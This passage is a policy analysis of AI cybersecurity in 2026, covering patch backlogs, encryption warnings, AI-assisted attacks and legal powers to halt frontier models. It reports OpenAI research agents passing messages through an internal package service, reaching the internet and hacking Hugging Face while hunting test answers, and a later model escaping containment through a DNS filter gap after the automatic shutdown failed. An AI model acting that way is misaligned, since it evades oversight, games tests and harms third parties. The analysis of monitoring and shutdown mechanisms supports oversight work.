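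In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Zhipu had one in less than four. Power and water companies, which tend to replace equipment slowly, got less time than the software makers. Newcomers also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which were sensible for a dangerous model but probably shut out the organisations with the weakest defences.

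OpenAI ran a similar scheme for vetted users, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The first organisations it named in April included open-source security teams, researchers and large companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI began letting approved security firms use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell. This could reach many more defenders, since a hospital would not need its own agreement with OpenAI, though it would still have to buy the product.

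Anthropic gave defenders a head start over other users of Mythos Preview by withholding the model from general release, although SB 53 would have let the company publish its report and start selling the model on the same day. A warning alone would not have given defenders that head start.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools in the spring. But some outside tests suggest that Mythos was better at carrying out whole attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

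### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws in the partners' software remain unfixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly.

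The results are easier to follow for open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and keeps a public count. By May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to figures relayed by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 fixes and 26,153 possible flaws as of early September, around the time the Zhipu model appeared. Many of these may be false alarms or repeats, but even if only half the possible flaws were real, maintainers had fixed about 3 percent of them before the head start ended.

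The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), show where the work piles up:

| Step | Count by November 2, 2026 | Main obstacle | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | 37,966 | Very little | Anthropic |
| Check that it is real | 6,376 checked, 6,009 confirmed | Too few human reviewers | Anthropic, which engaged six security firms |
| Report it to the maintainers | 5,087 | Too few reviewers; overloaded maintainers | Anthropic |
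| Write and release a fix | 629 | Maintainers' time | Companies, foundations and unpaid volunteers |
| Install the fix | Not counted | Testing, downtime, lack of staff | Every user of the software |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so the steps are not a strict sequence. Those reports may include false alarms, and checking them takes the maintainers' time.

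The backlog is growing. Between May and November, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 3,500 and its count of fixes by 532. At the pace of September and October, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already have. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because many of the reports are recent and some describe bugs that nobody needs to fix. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the repair.

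VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen attributes the difference to two sets of figures that Anthropic publishes. VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of findings, while the total of 629 includes every fix maintainers released, even if they never answered the report. By that count, maintainers released 208 fixes after early September.

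VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also cites a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. This is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as two of Anthropic's own entries that turned out to describe the same flaw.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on volunteers is better supported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Too many exaggerated warnings give maintainers good reason to respond more slowly to later ones.

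### Who pays for the repairs?

Anthropic found in May that maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The queue of reports caused a longer delay, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, partly because they did not have to wait for an outside volunteer. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic product to fix over 2,100 flaws.

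Reliance on volunteers is a weakness that no shutdown order would fix. The OpenJS Foundation supports much of the JavaScript software behind websites, and its team that catalogues security flaws stopped work from September 17 to October 6 to rest. No emergency came up, but September was still the team's busiest month on record, with 34 flaws published before the break. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and repair in the JavaScript world (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*), so a government can't sensibly order them to work faster.

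Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised $35 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits. Credits pay for a model to find flaws or draft repairs, but there are too few people who can judge whether a repair is safe. Donations can pay those people directly, but they are a small part of the total. The credits will be worth more if models become good enough at writing repairs that maintainers can approve them quickly.

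There is a strong case for public funding of repairs to free software, because a company that uses the software benefits from them whether or not it contributed. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, asks policymakers for sustained investment in shared software and calls fixes "only the beginning".

The last step, installing the patch, is also slow. It took a median of 43 days in Verizon's data, even for flaws already under attack. In December, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

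A large bank may manage that, with staff on call and a spare system for testing updates. A small clinic may have one contractor, old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports, and no way to close for an afternoon if an update goes wrong. Like the rural carriers with Huawei equipment, the clinic would also bear the whole cost of work that partly benefits others. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and the agency called for urgent investment. More notice would help the clinic only if it had the money and people to act on it.

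### A warning about encryption

Secure websites and messages rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such machines. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

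On November 16, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers a set of new results on lattices, including a quantum attack. It published the results on November 30, and the cryptographers released their assessment the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The panel found that the attack does not threaten NIST's standards in practice. For a lattice made of *k* blocks of size *n*, the attack takes roughly n^(poly(k) · log n) steps, where poly(k) is a polynomial in *k*. If designers kept *k* fixed and made the blocks larger, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which increases the exponent. Even against the weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum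 operations.

The panel expects people to improve the attack soon, but nobody yet knows whether improvements will make it practical. The panel still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can swap schemes.

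This warning met most of the conditions for being useful. Experts had two weeks to check it, and the published assessment listed the systems affected, the severity of the danger and the steps to take. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

Another warning that week was much harder to use. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not describe them. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's lattice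 work. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The US government's messages conflict less than Kobie (2026) suggests in *Confused by warnings?*, which describes the government as saying there was no immediate threat while its own NSA disagreed. The NSA signed the reassuring statement, and it addressed its more urgent advice mainly to people who run the government's most sensitive networks. Those networks hold information that must stay secret for decades, so the same danger justifies faster action there than at an online shop. But a shop owner who read both statements could easily have concluded that the matter could wait.

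### What advice can and can't speed up

The NSA had a deadline to back up its warning for national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the next stage of the agency's existing timetable for those systems begins on January 1, 2027. The NSA had published its list of approved algorithms in 2022, so operators and suppliers had years to plan. By contrast, most companies, hospitals and local governments have only advice. In Britain, the NCSC responded to the NSA's warning by pointing to its own 2025 timetable, which gives organisations until 2035 to finish.

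Voluntary advice can work quickly when a few companies can make a change for everybody. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum encryption, because browser makers and large web companies had switched it on. Most users never noticed. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reported that several technology companies joined the NSA's call in December 2026. Those companies are well placed to make the same change in other products.

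Advice has less effect on equipment that somebody has to replace by hand, such as a payment terminal or the controls of a water plant. The owner must find out which encryption it uses, wait for the supplier to offer a replacement, and pay for it. A legal deadline would give both of them a reason to start, but the supplier would still have to make the new parts. Neither advice nor a deadline can protect data that an attacker has already copied in the hope of decrypting it later.

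It is too early to say whether the December warnings sped up anyone's plans. A useful test would be to count how many organisations had listed their vulnerable systems, ordered replacements and switched over before the warnings, and to count again a year after them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most organisations never had access to Mythos Preview, but they did have public warnings. The Record reported that Whitehouse told them in the spring to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered old flaws. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said of AI's effect on hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Over the summer, public agencies passed on the NCSC's list of five urgent steps in publications such as the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*.

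These warnings were well timed. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some attacks disabled systems, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

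Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But reports can outnumber attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report a breach.

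On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Organisations not yet attacked could still use the warning, but it came about two months too late for the first targets.

### Did preparation fail, come late or limit the damage?

The NCSC's account suggests that many victims had enough warning and did not act on it. The agency saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and it said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. An attacker's tool might find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, where a person might have overlooked it for years. The agency has some interest in this conclusion, since it wrote much of the advice that victims ignored. It also knows only about incidents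 it detects or victims report.

If the NCSC is right, Project Glasswing prepared defenders for a different kind of attack from the one that came. Its partners repaired previously unknown flaws deep inside widely used software, while attackers got in through known weaknesses that each organisation had to fix for itself. The repairs may still help later. On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit the newly discovered flaws at a similar rate (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

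VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. But the number would also be low if the flaws were fixed early, or if attackers didn't need new flaws because old ones still worked.

The published attack totals can't show whether warnings helped defenders prepare, because they count attacks that succeeded or that somebody noticed and leave out those that failed because a defender had prepared. Investigators could learn much more by recording four dates for each break-in: when the weakness became known, when a fix was available, when the victim installed it, and when the attacker got in.

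- If most attackers used weaknesses that had had a fix for months, preparation failed.
- If most got in before a fix existed, or within days of its release, the warning came too late for the people who had to respond.
- If attempts rose much faster than successful break-ins, or losses per break-in fell, preparation probably limited the damage.

Researchers could also test whether warnings helped defenders by using the staggered start of Project Glasswing. They could compare break-ins at organisations that joined in April or June with those at similar organisations that joined later. They would have to allow for Anthropic's security requirements, because partners that met them early were probably safer to begin with. Anthropic and the partners have the necessary data, but companies seldom volunteer details of their break-ins.

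### Do public warnings help attackers?

Attackers read security announcements too. When maintainers release a fix for open-source software, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and target people who have not installed the fix. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents now make this much faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Even hints that appear before an official announcement may be enough to find the flaw.

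The software industry's usual compromise is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after releasing a fix if that comes sooner. The delay protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw independently, which they are more likely to do as good AI models spread. A shorter delay would suit organisations that patch within days but hurt small ones that take months.

Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claims harder to check. Schneier complained that the company expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company recorded the finding earlier and has not changed its account since, though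 this does not prove that the flaw was serious.

The encryption warnings show the same trade-off. Anthropic could publish its lattice attack because nobody can carry it out, and publication let other cryptographers look for mistakes and improvements. The agencies withheld the other discovery, which affects systems in use, so neither attackers nor most defenders learned much from the announcement. Officials can tell the main software suppliers privately, as they often do with serious flaws, and the suppliers can then protect small customers through an ordinary update.

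The objection is weakest against the kind of warning that SB 53 requires. A developer can report that its model can break into corporate networks without saying how, and criminals with access to the model could discover that ability by trying it. The attacks that the NCSC described in the autumn used familiar weaknesses and tools that any attacker could already get, so they did not depend on secrets from such reports.

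## Would a power to halt models have changed more?

California's officials could not order OpenAI to stop anything in July 2026. They would have had more authority under SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, or under the emergency powers the state's Government Operations Agency proposed in November 2026. European officials gained similar powers in August. These powers probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying it out. A power to halt models could have mattered more in the following weeks, when OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to restart.

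### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the computing threshold that SB 53 later adopted. The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model and any modified versions under the developer's control. It also required the developer to describe in writing when it would shut a model down, so the developer would have controlled the shutdown.

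The state would have had to go through a court to halt a model. If a developer broke the law, the attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction, even before anyone was harmed. California judges can issue a temporary restraining order on about a day's notice, but the attorney general must first have enough information to request one.

The bill would also have produced more warnings than SB 53 does. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a reportable incident was one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A model acting without a user's request could qualify, as could a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if no one was injured. Developers would have had 72 hours to report. Wiener therefore has a good argument that OpenAI would have had to report the July attack, provided the models involved were large enough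 to be covered.

The bill met unusual resistance. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which he argued could give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it might hold back innovation.

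Newsom did not object to shutdown switches in themselves. His complaint about size also fits poorly with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which had the same computing threshold. Industry opposition probably mattered at least as much as his stated reasons.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models, including those that American companies sell in Europe. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Three articles give the Commission its main powers:

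- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including source code.
- Article 93 lets it tell a developer to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

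A developer that refuses a Commission "request" under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, but must normally comply while the case continues.

The Commission could first use these powers on August 2, 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It has apparently not forced any major model off the market since then, as that would have been widely reported. It may have asked for documents without announcing it.

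An earlier start would probably not have helped much in July. The act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the more capable of the models involved. The Commission could have acted against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, but withdrawing it from European customers would not have stopped a test inside OpenAI's research systems.

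The EU act may matter more for OpenAI's missing risk ratings. OpenAI promised those ratings in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers models under the act. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI why it released three models without the ratings, and could demand evidence that Cal OES has no power to demand.

### California's proposed emergency orders

California's November proposal would require developers to prepare shutdown procedures and have someone verify them. It would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. Lost Coast Outpost reported that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

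American food law works similarly. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall, but it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If it issues an order, it must offer the company a hearing within two days. The agency did not issue its first order until 2018, against a company that would not recall products contaminated with salmonella. Other companies often recall food voluntarily, partly because they know the agency can force them to.

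Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" is a judgement rather than a measurement. It makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, outlined by three House members on November 19, to let officials stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing events that an outsider can check, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test or an automatic shutdown failing.

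They would also have to decide who gives the order and how soon a court can review it. California's general law on emergency decisions by state agencies offers a starting point. It lets an agency act against an immediate danger to public safety if the agency has specified in advance the circumstances in which it may do so. The agency has to give only as much notice as is practicable. It must then begin a full proceeding within ten days, and the company can go to court in the meantime.

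The ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed would have gone further. It would have required companies to notify a state commission before expanding a model's capabilities, and allowed the commission to delay the expansion in limited circumstances. Officials could have acted before an emergency, but they would have had to judge what a more capable model might do.

The November proposal also includes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. A cap would not have affected the July attack, since OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. The cap would also be hard to define. An engineer who asks an AI assistant to write training code is already using AI to build AI, and few people would want to ban that. The state could limit how much computing power a developer spends on automated research, but better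 models would get more research done within the same limit.

### What an order could have stopped in July

OpenAI knew something was wrong before the attack began. Its agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplies software packages, and had also used it to reach the internet. On July 4 the service became unstable and stopped. The next day OpenAI began treating the failure as a security incident, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

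It took OpenAI two more weeks to work out what had happened. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on July 16 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack Hugging Face had just announced affected OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face already had.

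| Period | What people knew | What a halt order could have done |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 3 | OpenAI had noticed irregular activity | Prevented the attack, if somebody had understood the activity |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI was investigating the failed service | Prevented the attack, if officials had stopped all hacking tests until OpenAI found the cause |
| July 9–13 | Hugging Face detected an attack but did not know who was behind it | Very little, because nobody knew whom to order |
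| July 16–20 | The public knew about the attack, but OpenAI had not traced it to its own models | Nothing for Hugging Face, because the attack was over |
| From July 21 | OpenAI had admitted its role | Kept risky tests stopped until an outsider had checked the new safeguards |

The four days from July 5 were the best opportunity, but an official who received a report then would have read about a broken software service. Few officials would shut down a laboratory over that. An automatic rule might have worked better, such as one that suspends tests of hacking models whenever the systems around them fail for unknown reasons.

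There was little time once the attack began. According to Willison, the agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

The emergency power proposed in November would not have applied if the state could use it only against a company that refuses to act. OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop its agents, so it had not refused to.

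A broader power could have been useful from July 21. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that right after the incident the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case which other work could resume. With a power to halt, the state could have required an outside expert to check the new safeguards before work resumed. It would have had 61 days to do this before another model escaped on September 20.

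### How OpenAI stopped without orders

OpenAI halted or delayed its own work at least four times between July and October.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on new models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | Signs that Astra, then unreleased, was dangerously good at hacking, and the July attack |
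| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet |
| Reported September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends |

The September escape shows that a company's procedures can fail even when it wants to stop a model. A research model found a gap in the filter on the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

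OpenAI had announced in August that its staff should pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. They missed that deadline by about two hours. SB 1047 might have helped, because it would have legally required a working shutdown system before training began.

OpenAI has since built a better stop mechanism called Control Room, which is listed under November 9 on its *Safety* news page. It stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. 日本時事新聞 explains that it works on the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop too. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, and most of the delay in September came before that.

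Internal testing and monitoring triggered most of these halts. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The company had promised in the framework to pause development at that level, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The September pause followed an alert from OpenAI's own monitors, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of company standards.

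Publicity was part of the reason for the monitoring, though. OpenAI acknowledged that before July it had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after the attack, and the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the runs it watches. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have done less monitoring and taken longer to notice the September escape.

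The threat of new laws may have had some influence, but the timing does not prove it. Kuang reported that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session and ordered a study of kill switches in the days before September 20. But the escape alone is enough to explain the pause. Control Room came 50 days after the failed shutdown and nine days before California published its recommendations, so both engineering needs and politics could have sped it up. By then, OpenAI was also urging governments to enact safety and security requirements, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

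SB 53 probably had less effect. It gave OpenAI a legal reason to keep its promise to pause, but the Preparedness Framework is older than the law. OpenAI also says the framework covers practices beyond what the law requires.

These halts weaken the claim that only an order can stop a frontier developer, but they also show the limits of relying on the developer to stop itself. OpenAI chose what to stop, judged its own fixes and decided when to resume, and outsiders know about the halts mostly from its own statements. Other companies could choose differently. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but no official had the authority to check its judgment and overrule it if necessary.

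### When California halted a robotaxi company

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can already stop an AI product. It issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend those permits immediately if the cars endanger the public.

The DMV used this power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped operating its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where the DMV had no authority.

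The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging, and that the DMV heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. But in 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The Cruise case is encouraging for supporters of a halting power, since a state agency without a world-class AI laboratory used one sensibly. But the agency took 22 days to act, and much of the delay came from missing information. The crash also happened on a public street, where other people could see the injured woman, while a model's escape from a test inside a company may have no outside witnesses.

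### Would officials use the power well?

Some halts would be mistakes. In the earlier worked example, halting the model at every alarm gives a lower expected loss than preparing at every alarm, as long as false alarms occur in fewer than two-thirds of the cases where no harm is coming. At that threshold, nearly three-quarters of all alarms would be false. This limit is surprisingly high, but it depends on the example's invented loss figures. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could injure patients, so officials should need much stronger evidence for that than for a fairly minor step such as suspending one laboratory test for a week.

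Officials can also make the opposite mistake and fail to halt something dangerous. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the fault. The agency had the power to ground the planes but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the agency grounded the planes three days later, after many other countries had done so. There was no guarantee that California's officials would be more willing to stop a product made by one of the state's largest companies.

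Political misuse is a serious risk, as the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic showed. A governor could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised him, or spare one that had donated to his campaign. Published triggers for a shutdown order would make this harder, as would a rule that the order expires after a few days unless a judge extends it. The danger would remain even with both, because judges often defer to officials who say there is an emergency.

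Companies would also raise free-speech objections. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, and millions of people use chatbots to write and find information. But in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the app had 170 million American users. The Court found that Congress had good reason to worry about China's access to their data. An order to stop a hacking test should be easier to defend, since it would not keep the public from reading or writing anything. Disclosure laws face free-speech objections too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other controversial content.

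California's lack of expertise is a harder objection to answer. Cal OES mainly deals with fires, earthquakes and floods, and would struggle to judge whether a laboratory's network is isolated from the internet. The verifiers under SB 813 could advise it, but none existed yet in 2026. Until then, the state would do better with simple triggers for halting a model, such as the model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. An official could recognize that without understanding how the model works.

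A power to halt could also reduce early warning, because companies may tell an agency less if it can stop their work. Cruise had a strong reason to leave out the worst part of its account. An AI developer that could lose weeks of training would likewise have one more reason to decide that an incident is not reportable.

Aviation has dealt with this by separating those who collect reports from those who punish. Pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration with reports of their own mistakes, so since 1976 they have sent the reports to NASA, which removes the pilots' names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. California could similarly separate the staff who receive incident reports from those who issue orders, and it could punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. But the state could not promise to leave a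 developer alone after every prompt report, because it would first have to stop any agents still loose on the internet.

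## What can governments do once an equivalent model is open?

A halt order works only on a model that somebody controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The restriction was temporary, but it had much the same effect as a shutdown order.

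Four days after the directive, Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. Nobody could have switched that model off in the same way, because people who have downloaded the weights can run them without Z.ai's servers or permission. Their copies would keep working even if Z.ai deleted its own.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or improve safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train it not to. Retraining isn't always necessary. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, reports that GLM-5.2 never refused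 when given ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit a flaw.

If officials shut down a closed model after an equivalent open model has been released, law-abiding customers lose access and attackers switch to the open one. The shutdown bill described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) would not solve this problem, because it would let the Department of Homeland Security give orders to leading AI companies but not to everyone who holds a copy of a model.

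### How far behind are open models?

Evaluators estimate the open-weight lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several such estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026) and AISI have published others.

| Ability | Open model tested | Lag | Source |
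|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Single hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
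| Hacking overall | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. Epoch's figure for the lag in general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

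OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. If the latest hacking estimate holds, anyone will be able to download an equivalent model by January or February 2027. Even an urgent California bill signed that February would then probably come too late to deal with the model's abilities.

These estimates can make open models look more capable than they are because developers sometimes train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test of software engineering.

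An average score can also hide a failure at the most important step. In July, British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It earned 32 percent of the available marks but never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

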